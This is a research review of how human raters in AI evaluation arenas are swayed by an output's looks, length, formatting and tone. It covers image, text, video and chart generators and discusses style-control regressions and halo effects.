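FLUX.1-dev led on quality and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium led on faithfulness. The quality votes separate the generators far better than the faithfulness votes. The gap between first and last place is 308 points for quality, so the leader should win about 85% of comparisons with the weakest generator. For faithfulness the gap is 55 points, so the leader should win about 58%. With 459 comparisons spread over ten pairings, chance could easily have produced the faithfulness ranking. The prompts are also easy to satisfy, since almost any plausible portrait fits a prompt for an accountant.

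DALL·E 3 came last on quality but second on faithfulness, so voters sometimes gave their two votes to different images. This split comes mostly from the German battles, since DALL·E 3 came last on both questions in English. It automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English, which probably helped it come first on faithfulness in German.

The Artificial Analysis arena's ranking resembles the quality ranking more than the faithfulness ranking. FLUX.1-dev and Midjourney v6.1 take the top two places for both quality and arena votes, while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the leader on faithfulness, comes last of the five in the arena. It also comes last of the three generators ranked by the other arena, run by the company fal. This would be expected if looks drive arena votes, but five generators are very few, and Klassert and colleagues suspect that their faithfulness ranking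 may differ from the arenas' because of their narrow focus on occupational portraits.

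## Do looks sway raters who are asked about something else?

Looks do sway raters, at least when they are asked about the quality of portraits. In a 47-person experiment, participants who ranked faces by "image fidelity/quality" tended to put the more attractive face first, even when both images were real photographs. Whether looks also sway ratings of faithfulness to a prompt is less clear, because nobody seems to have tested this directly. Several datasets contain separate human ratings of looks and faithfulness for the same images, but these ratings can be correlated without any halo effect.

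### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described the faces as AI-generated, but only two in each set were. The other two were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces "in terms of image fidelity/quality" and others "in terms of your aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

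This deception allowed a cleaner comparison. A generated face can be both unattractive and visibly distorted, and either could explain a low rank. Generated faces were also generally more attractive than photographed ones, according to *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which covered 27 image generators. About 23% of the generated faces scored above the median professional fashion model on automatic measures of attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing only the two photographs in each set, checking whether the one a participant ranked higher was also the one that participant found more attractive.

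More attractive faces usually ranked higher, whether participants were asked about fidelity/quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if attractiveness and rank were unrelated. Faces that participants found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiar faces did not tend to rank higher.

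The link with attractiveness was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), but the test was one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers predicted this direction because ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions mentioned personal taste the least, seemed to favor attractive faces less than other reward models did. But 47 people is a small sample for comparing two groups, so it is plausible, though not established, that asking about fidelity weakens the effect.

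Choosing the more attractive face is a good answer under the aesthetic wording, but whether it is a good answer under the other wording depends on what participants took "quality" to mean. Someone who thinks an attractive face makes a better picture has arguably answered the question as asked.

Participants also had to put the photographs in order and could not call them equal. Two portraits without obvious defects give a rater very little to go on, so even a slight pull towards the more attractive face can settle the order. The comparison of photographs therefore doesn't show that attractiveness outweighs a visible defect. (In a leaderboard that the researchers simulated from the same rankings, attractive generated faces did beat less attractive photographs, but those generated faces may have had few visible defects.)

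Another weakness is that the photographs showed different people, and the more attractive celebrities may also have had better lighting or photographers. None of the photographs carried the collection's "blurry" label, but that rules out only one kind of difference. Participants also ranked the faces before rating their attractiveness, so putting a face first may have led them to call it attractive. A reanalysis could instead use the attractiveness labels that come with CelebA-HQ, which were made by other people.

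### Attractive faces and realism

Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, collected the ratings in the opposite order and asked a question with a right answer. They showed participants 109 photographs of faces for half a second each and asked them to rate every face for attractiveness, beauty, trustworthiness and familiarity. They then told participants that about half of the faces were AI-generated. Participants saw all the faces again for half a second each and placed each one on a slider between "fake" and "real". All the faces were real, but the 145 participants in the final sample judged 44% of them to be fake.

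The more attractive men found a face, the more likely they were to think it was real. Women thought attractive and unattractive faces were real more often than those in between. This analysis covered only faces that matched the participant's sexual orientation. For men, the result also held when the researchers replaced the participants' own ratings with the average attractiveness scores that came with the photographs, so an earlier decision about a face can't explain it.

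Attractiveness had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in judgments. The study was also exploratory, and the researchers changed some of the questions and the analysis after preregistering them. They cite an experiment with artificial faces that found the opposite, with more attractive faces seeming less real. Participants saw each image for half a second, which is too short to look for flaws such as a malformed ear, so raters with unlimited time may rely less on attractiveness.

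Both studies concern how good or how real a face looks. Neither gave participants a prompt to check the image against.

### Separate ratings of looks and faithfulness

If looks raise ratings of faithfulness, the effect should appear when the same people rate both. In *AGIQA-3K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 21 graduate students score 2,982 images from six generators. The students used two sliders on the same screen, one for faithfulness and one for "perception", which covered blur, artifacts, unreal lighting and aesthetics together. They rated 213 images in a session of about half an hour, or roughly one every eight seconds. Rating both qualities together and so quickly should, if anything, encourage a halo effect.

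The two scores still diverged as prompts got longer. Midjourney's perception score stayed high, but its faithfulness score fell because its images missed more of the requested details. An overwhelming halo effect would have kept the faithfulness score high too, though a weaker one may have made the drop smaller.

Li and colleagues also varied Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. Doubling it made the images look markedly worse and did not raise their faithfulness score. A halo effect could explain this if the images became more faithful but raters marked them down for being ugly. But requested objects are also harder to recognize in a distorted image, and the default setting may already have been strong enough for these prompts.

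*Q-Eval-100K* (Zhang, Kou et al., 2025) collected separate scores for visual quality and faithfulness on a much larger scale, for 60,000 images and 40,000 videos. The two scores had similar distributions for some generators but not for others. Experts agreed on scores for a sample of the outputs, and the team rejected any batch of ratings whose correlation with those scores was 0.8 or less. This check should catch careless raters, but it can't catch a halo effect that the experts share.

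Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, used a procedure that should weaken a halo effect. Their 27 trained annotators first marked the defects and mismatches in an image, then clicked on the words of the prompt that the image didn't match. They then scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility (roughly, freedom from defects), faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. Three annotators judged each of about 18,000 images, which took around 3,000 hours, or more than three minutes per judgment on average. The median in Otani and colleagues' main experiment was 18 seconds.

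Liang and colleagues also trained an automatic predictor on these scores that received only the image. On about 1,000 test images, its predictions correlated at 0.37 with the human aesthetics scores but at only 0.11 with the faithfulness scores. This gives a rough idea of how closely the two human scores were related. Call their correlation $\rho$. If the predictions of aesthetics are related to faithfulness only through aesthetics, they should correlate with the faithfulness scores at $0.37 \times \rho$. A predictor trained on faithfulness itself should do at least as well as that, so

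$$0.37 \times \rho \le 0.11, \quad \text{or} \quad \rho \le 0.3 \text{ approximately}$$

Chance alone could put this limit anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the predictor may not have learned all it could. Still, the estimate suggests a fairly weak relationship.

The MHP votes suggest a closer link between looks and faithfulness judgments, since an aesthetics predictor matched 69% of those judgments. The difference may come from the annotators' procedure or from the images. Zhang and colleagues built MHP from nine generators of three types, while Liang and colleagues took their images from Pick-a-Pic, which consists mostly of images from variants of Stable Diffusion. A wider range of generators is more likely to include some that do badly on both looks and faithfulness.

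### What a correlation can show

In the halo model from the worked example, an image's faithfulness rating is $F + hA$, where $F$ is the rating it would get without a halo, $A$ its appeal and $h$ the strength of the halo. Then

$$\text{cov}(A,\; F + hA) = \text{cov}(A, F) + h \times \text{var}(A)$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first term on the right depends on the images and the second on the halo, but we can calculate only their sum from the ratings.

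The first term is positive when better generators produce images that are both more appealing and more faithful. Suppose a new generator's images score on average 2 points higher than an old one's on both appeal and faithfulness, and within each generator the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst pools equal numbers of images from both, the gap between the generators adds 1 to the variance of each score, bringing it to 2. The two scores share only the added variance, so their correlation is 1/2, or 0.5, even without a halo effect.

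In Otani and colleagues' ratings of images for 1,000 captions, the result depends heavily on what an analyst pools. Fidelity in this table means realism rather than appeal, but the problem is the same.

| Source of the images | Fidelity (1–5) | Faithfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 |

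Across all five rows, the two averages correlate at 0.75, which might look like a strong halo. Across the first three they correlate at −0.94, because the least realistic generator followed the captions best. The raters and questions were the same throughout. (Three generators are far too few for the negative figure to mean much, and on two other sets of prompts the three did not differ significantly in faithfulness.)

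A single fault can also rightly lower both ratings. In their guidelines for annotators, Xu and colleagues count a unicorn with more than one horn as an error in the image, but it is also a poor match for a prompt that asks for a unicorn.

A weak correlation between ratings of looks and ratings of instruction following doesn't rule out a halo effect. When generators trade one quality for the other, as Midjourney seems to have done with long prompts, the qualities themselves are negatively correlated. A halo effect could offset that correlation and make the ratings look unrelated.

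Existing data could help show whether an image's appeal sways ratings of its faithfulness. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) contains human ratings of how faithful each image is overall and how well it matches particular elements of the prompt. If a separate group of people rated the same images for appeal, an analyst could compare images that match the same elements and check whether the more attractive ones received higher overall ratings. Liang and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison between images with the same number of prompt words marked as wrong, preferably for one prompt and one generator at a time. Even then, the more attractive images might be more faithful in ways that the annotators' marks don't capture.

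### The missing experiment

The two-style test described earlier would remove the first term, because both versions of an image have the same content. No one seems to have published such an experiment with generated images. Mannering and colleagues believe they were the first to measure the bias towards attractive faces in votes on generated images, but they asked about quality and taste.

The experiment would need many pairs of images besides the cookie and bottles, with different prompts and styles, because any single change of style may make some object easier or harder to see. A separate group should rate the images' appeal, so that participants can't use their ratings to justify their earlier choices.

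Some of the images should contain faults, because a halo effect has almost no room to raise the rating of an image that is already correct. Otani and colleagues' raters gave real photographs an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness. A picture that shows four bottles when the prompt asked for a different number leaves more room for the rating to rise.

The plain versions should also be very plain, in case the effect of looks saturates, as Gulati and colleagues suspected it did in their beauty-filter study. The filter significantly changed how intelligent and trustworthy people seemed, except among the 79 of 462 who were already highly attractive in their original photographs.

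Detecting a small halo would take many ratings. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1, a common rule of thumb calls for about 180 independent ratings of each version to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points, and about 1,600 to detect a difference of 0.1. The same data would show how much a missing bottle lowers the rating. If a missing bottle lowers the rating by a full point and warm light raises it by only 0.1, the halo would matter mainly when two images are almost equally faithful.

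## Do length, formatting and tone win votes for text answers?

In four text arenas, longer answers won more votes than shorter ones, and lists, bold text or an upbeat tone often helped too. It is harder to say how much of this preference is a mistake than it is with images. Evening light isn't part of a request for one cookie and five bottles, but an extra paragraph may be useful to someone who asks how to descale a kettle. Length and formatting are easier to measure than an image's appeal, because a program can count words and bold passages exactly, while measuring appeal requires another round of ratings.

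### How style control works

Style control adds the two answers' style to the Bradley-Terry regression, so a model gets less credit for votes it won by writing long or heavily formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the source of the regression described earlier, Li and colleagues do this in three steps.

A program first counts four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and its headers, list items and bold passages. It then turns each pair of counts into a single number. For length, this is

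$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total matters because the same difference can be trivial or large. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens look about equally long, but the same 20-token difference makes a 40-token answer twice as long as a 20-token one. The division gives 20/1020, or about 0.02, in the first case and 20/60, or about 0.33, in the second. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers in the arena.

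In the last step, the four numbers enter the Bradley-Terry formula next to the strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The fit estimates the strengths $\xi$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If a model wins more often against similarly strong opponents when its answer is longer, the length coefficient is positive. When two answers have the same style, every $z$ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how often a model would win if its answers matched its opponents' in length and amount of formatting.

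The idea came from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which applied a similar correction to an automatic judge. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's ranking presumably had no such correction at the time, so the automatic judge seems to have favoured long answers even more than people did.

### Length and tone in Chatbot Arena

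In the 2024 data, length had a coefficient of 0.249. Since $e^{0.249}$ is about 1.28, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of about 0.03 or less, which change a 50% chance by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

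GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place under style control, and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but it doesn't explain all of these changes. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini only to 8th place, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th. A model's change in rank depends on how unusual its answers are as well as on the coefficients, and when scores are close, a few points can move a model several places.

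In April 2025 the arena, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone to the features its adjusted ranking controls for. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Emoji made almost no difference (−0.004). Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a drier tone, rose.

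The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer, so tone probably explains only part of the gap. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where following the instruction means giving a harsh answer.

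### A small arena with different results

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. People at a conference and online then compared the assistants' answers and voted. The agents received these votes and trained their assistants further before a second round of voting. *RSI Arena* estimated its style coefficients the same way as LMSYS, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

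| Feature | Chatbot Arena 2024 | Chatbot Arena 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, list items and bold text had larger estimated effects than length. But those estimates rest on only 795 votes, and the 95% interval for length runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so length may have had no effect of its own or a larger one than lists. In the second round, with 1,096 votes, length had the largest effect and bold text had none. List items are the only feature whose interval stays above zero in both rounds.

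In simple counts from the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, meaning votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the company's own chat application, where an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Like the win rates for tone, these counts don't adjust for differences between the models.

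### Bold text and vocabulary in a French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes covering 116 models on Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. They measured more features than LMSYS had, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They calculated variety as the average share of distinct words in a 50-word window moved through each answer. This measure was almost unrelated to length, whereas the share of distinct words in a whole text falls as the text gets longer.

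The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation changed the odds of winning. The first column covers each formatting feature alone, the second covers all five together, and the third adds length and language.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
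| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

(The last column uses 127,092 votes, because some answers lacked a language measurement. Zilinskas and colleagues also standardized the plain difference between answers instead of dividing by the total, so their figures aren't on the same scale as those from Chatbot Arena.)

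Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the others' effects. Bold text and vocabulary variety held up best, but neither is decisive in a single battle. In an even contest, an 11.0% rise in the odds lifts the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and a 16.8% rise lifts it to 53.9%.

Vocabulary variety doesn't fit well under presentation. A voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, and the variety may come from content, such as technical or topic-specific terms. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed capitalized words as a rough way to exclude names, the association fell only to 13.3%.

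The association with bold text was 15.8% when people voted after a single prompt but 3.1% when they had exchanged several messages with the models. Perhaps voters rely less on looks once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. Voters also choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully from the start. In a regression that did not control for length or language, the association ranged from 15% in education to 64% in politics and government.

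Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st on the live Compar:IA leaderboard, which controls for length and formatting by default, and 47th without that control.

### Errors that raters miss

An arena voter who votes for a long answer may just like long answers. To test whether style keeps voters from noticing mistakes, researchers need answers with known mistakes.

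In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct and others contained factual or language errors, and each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before answering. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

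| Version | Crowdworkers' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

When crowdworkers were the judges, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while filling a long answer with major errors lowered its score by only 66. A long answer full of errors should therefore beat a short correct one in about 58% of crowdworkers' comparisons. When experts judge, the short correct answer should win about 69% of the time. Some of the errors could be spotted without research, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day in an answer about coping with stress.

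The crowdworkers had some reason to prefer longer answers, since Wu and Aji note that "level of detail" was among the criteria. Crowdworkers and experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the experts' scores are rough because they rest on 200 comparisons spread over twelve versions. The gap between the two groups on major errors is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are unreliable.

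Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident the answers sounded instead of their length. They told language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the errors in each answer. The instructions might also have changed the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

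Crowdworkers missed factual errors and cases where the answer changed information given in the prompt. They missed more of both in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Changing the prompt's information is a failure of faithfulness, so style did affect a judgment close to instruction following. But assertiveness made no significant difference to how often raters reported that an answer broke the prompt's length or format requirements. Raters can check these requirements by looking at the answer, which is easier than checking facts. The researchers measured missed errors against their own counts, and they knew what they expected to find.

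Hosking and colleagues also ran a small test of the halo effect by sometimes showing raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. One obvious failing seems to have made raters judge the answer's other qualities more harshly. An obvious strength could make them more generous, though this test doesn't show that.

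More recently, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reported that people evaluating language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and that fluent, well-cited answers could hide factual errors. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from the public PRISM dataset. Among answers to the same prompt, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, a larger difference than for any other feature they measured. People also rated their chosen answer as slightly more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals. This resembles a halo effect, but a longer answer may well be more informative, and the item doesn't separate informativeness from factual accuracy.

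### Is length a bias or a sign of quality?

The same ambiguity affects style control. Suppose that length itself sways voters by an amount $b$ per standard deviation, and that longer answers also tend to be more complete, which properly wins them a further $c$. The regression then estimates

$$\gamma = b + c$$

and, as with taste and halo in the worked example, no number of votes can separate the two. With the 2024 coefficient of 0.249, a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 43 points under style control. If $c$ is zero, the deduction corrects a distortion. If $b$ is zero, it penalizes the model for giving complete answers.

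Style control can even penalize a model for following the prompt. Suppose someone asks for ten French rivers as a bulleted list. One model returns ten bullets, and the other names seven rivers in a sentence. The first answer rightly wins, but it is also longer and has more list items. The regression includes these features of the answers but not what the prompt asked for, so it attributes part of the win to style.

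Several findings fit the view that length partly reflects quality. In Compar:IA, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% per standard deviation when the answers were shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% when they were longer. This could happen if the first extra sentences supply missing content and later ones are padding, or if the effect of appearance saturates, as in the beauty-filter study. In RSI Arena, the lowest-rated assistant of the first round wrote very short answers, a fifth of them under 150 characters. Style control raised its rating by 91 points, but it still came last, so its answers probably lacked more than length.

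Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to explain 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its explanations listed thoroughness as a reason for 39% of the votes, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. This is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, because a language model will readily attribute a longer answer's win to thoroughness, whatever the voter's reason was.

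Some people also want longer answers. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues detected written requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. So part of the effect of length comes from a fairly stable preference that people can describe.

In Compar:IA, style control did not make the ranking agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. We would expect better agreement if style control removed mainly distortion. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation fell to 0.70 after an adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Across seven benchmarks, the formatting adjustment lowered the correlation in all seven cases and the full adjustment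 in six. In RSI Arena, style control barely changed the correlation between benchmark results and human ratings, which went from 0.73 to 0.72.

This doesn't show that the raw rankings are better. All seven differences in Compar:IA could be due to chance, since each comparison covers only 10 to 38 models. GPT-5.3 is also missing from the comparison with the Epoch index. Many benchmarks require a short answer in a fixed format, where completeness hardly matters, so a correction could make a ranking better at measuring which chat answers are good without making it better at predicting mathematics scores.

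The regression may attribute an effect to a feature that has none. Scale AI included loading time among its style features and found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggested that users associate a wait with deeper thought, but also warned that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, examined Compar:IA answers that were delayed by congestion, which has little to do with their content. Slower answers gained no detectable advantage, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait. The two platforms differ, but the slower answers in Scale's data may have been preferred because they were better.

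The same study describes an accidental experiment on presentation. To save money, Compar:IA sometimes answered a repeated prompt with a stored answer from the same model, and a random draw decided when. New answers appeared on the screen as the model wrote them, while stored ones appeared almost at once. Among answers to the same prompt, using a stored copy lowered the chance of winning a decisive vote by 26 percentage points. The 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

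Voters gave reasons about the content of the answers, not their speed. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The words were identical, so the presentation changed how voters judged the content. Perhaps the instant answer seemed careless, which would be a halo effect, or perhaps voters skimmed it and missed things. The size of the effect may not carry over to other questions, because ten prompts account for 62% of the answers eligible for the draw and many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is.

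That experiment varied delivery, not length or formatting. In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials on both, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. An arena could test formatting simply by removing the bolding from a random half of one model's answers before anyone sees them, then comparing how often the two halves win. If bolding really raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%, reliably detecting the effect would take roughly 6,000 decisive votes on each version, or less than a tenth of the votes in the Compar:IA study.

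Length is harder to randomize, because a shortened answer usually loses some content. Researchers could instead lengthen answers by adding sentences that only repeat existing content. If the padded versions won more often, completeness could not be the reason, and the gain would be an estimate of $b$. If they lost more often, the result would be harder to interpret, because readers may dislike repetition but still favor longer answers when the extra sentences look new.

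## Are video, diagrams and web pages judged by their looks?

People probably judge video, diagrams and web pages partly by their looks, but they also seem to reward correctness, at least when they know what to check or use the output long enough to find its faults. Unlike in most work on still images, researchers can often test correctness separately, for example by checking whether a dropped apple falls, a chart shows the right numbers or a button works. The remaining difficulty is that models that do well on such tests often make better-looking outputs too.

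### Videos that show the wrong event

In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave video generators a still image and asked what would happen next, for example when a person quickly pulls a tablecloth away. A generator could respond with smooth, attractive footage in which the plates wrongly drift off with the cloth.

Fifteen trained annotators scored the videos from 1 to 5 for reasoning (whether the right thing happened), temporal consistency (no flicker or sudden jumps) and aesthetics. They saw eight anonymous videos per prompt and gave each one all three scores. Their instructions were to treat reasoning as the main criterion and not to reward good looks when a video got the event wrong, so they had more reason than most raters to judge reasoning separately from looks.

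The table shows seven of the eleven entries in the ranking, with results averaged equally over four types of prompt. The last column comes from an automated test in which one AI model answered questions about each video and another checked its answers.

| Generator | Reasoning | Consistency | Aesthetics | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.76 | 3.97 | 4.03 | 41.2% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 3.30 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 36.0% |
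| Kling | 3.08 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 34.0% |
| Wan 2.6 | 3.02 | 3.32 | 3.39 | 34.7% |
| Sora 2 (8 seconds) | 2.67 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 35.3% |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 1.76 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 19.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 18.5% |

The human rankings for reasoning, aesthetics and consistency are nearly the same. Seedance 2.0 is first and LTX 2.3 is last in all three. Veo's rank varies the most near the top, from second for reasoning to third for aesthetics and fourth for consistency. Across all eleven entries, the average scores for reasoning and aesthetics correlate at 0.96.

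A ranking like this can't show what people valued. When Wu, Cui and colleagues ranked the generators using only an automated judge's aesthetics scores, the order matched the human ranking as closely as when they used only its reasoning scores. The rank correlation was 0.98 both times. (The human ranking also contains looks by design. Nobody voted on pairs of videos. The researchers derived each preference from the three scores, giving reasoning a weight of 40% and the other two 30% each.)

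Annotators' reasoning scores didn't simply follow their aesthetics scores. On prompts about everyday and scientific knowledge, they rated Veo above Kling for reasoning (3.68 against 3.46) but well below it for aesthetics (3.46 against 3.99). They also gave Wan 2.2 14B about 0.6 points more for aesthetics than for reasoning.

Sora 2 might show a weaker halo effect in reverse, with its plainer videos unfairly losing marks for reasoning. It did about as well as Kling on the automated test, but annotators scored its reasoning 0.4 points lower and its aesthetics 0.8 points lower. This is only weak evidence, because the test results have margins of error of about six percentage points and the AI model answering the questions can misread a video.

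### What an automated judge implies about people

Wu, Cui and colleagues think that people's scores for different qualities tend to move together, but they infer this from an experiment on an AI judge. When the judge scored reasoning, consistency and aesthetics in a single answer, its scores for reasoning and consistency correlated at 0.770. When it scored each quality in a separate call, that correlation fell to 0.384, and the correlation between reasoning and aesthetics fell from 0.741 to 0.495.

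Using separate calls lowered the judge's agreement with human preferences, excluding ties, from 67.6% to 64.6%. If the higher correlations had been a flaw of the judge alone, agreement should have risen. The researchers concluded that annotators often give correlated scores too, because a video that gets the event wrong tends to lose marks for consistency and aesthetics as well.

The inference is plausible but weak. Scores from separate calls contain separate random errors, which lower the correlation between them even if the judge's underlying assessment hasn't changed. If such errors made up 30% of the variance in each score, an underlying correlation of 0.55 would appear as 0.385. The same errors would also reduce the judge's agreement with people. As explained earlier, correlated scores don't necessarily indicate a halo effect.

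### Physical errors that people overlook

Raters may also miss visible physical errors. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, cites several studies in which observers often failed to notice, or didn't mind, large inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections. A video can therefore look natural to people without being physically correct. Benchmarks such as Physics-IQ, which tests how well generators continue real physical events, measure something other than how realistic a video looks to viewers.

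Fukiage also shows a useful way to study such errors. In computer-rendered scenes, he mirrored the floor so that the shadows no longer fitted the objects standing on it, and asked people how natural each image looked. The mirrored version has almost the same colours and edges as the original, so any drop in its rating comes mainly from the error. The two-style test described earlier instead changes the looks and keeps the content fixed. A version of Fukiage's method for video could show which errors lower a generator's ratings and which go unnoticed.

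Existing ratings could also help. For *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 33 people judged videos separately on spatial quality, temporal quality and match with the prompt, and answered yes-or-no questions about the content. An analyst could use these answers to repeat, with videos, the comparison suggested earlier for images that match the same parts of a prompt.

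### Charts and diagrams

A chart leaves less room for interpretation than a landscape, and people seem to care whether it is right. In *Factuality Matters*, Zhuo, Han and colleagues (2025) had AI models edit charts, tables, mathematical figures and other diagrams. The researchers created the correct image for each task by changing the code that drew the original, so they knew exactly what the edited image should show.

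They then scored each model's attempt with questions about small details, such as the value of one bar. GPT-5 answered the questions using the edited image, and an automated check compared its answers with the correct ones. Details the edit was supposed to change counted for 90% of the score, and details that should have stayed the same counted for 10%. Without this weighting, a model could score well by returning the original chart.

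Separately, people compared the models' edits, and their votes produced an Elo-style rating for each model. The question-based score correlated with these ratings at 0.92 when GPT-5 answered the questions and at 0.87 when a weaker model did. PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of how closely the pixels match the correct image, correlated with them at only 0.69 and 0.70. The score fitted people's ratings best with the 90/10 weighting and much less well with 70/30 or 60/40, which suggests that voters mostly rewarded models for making the requested change.

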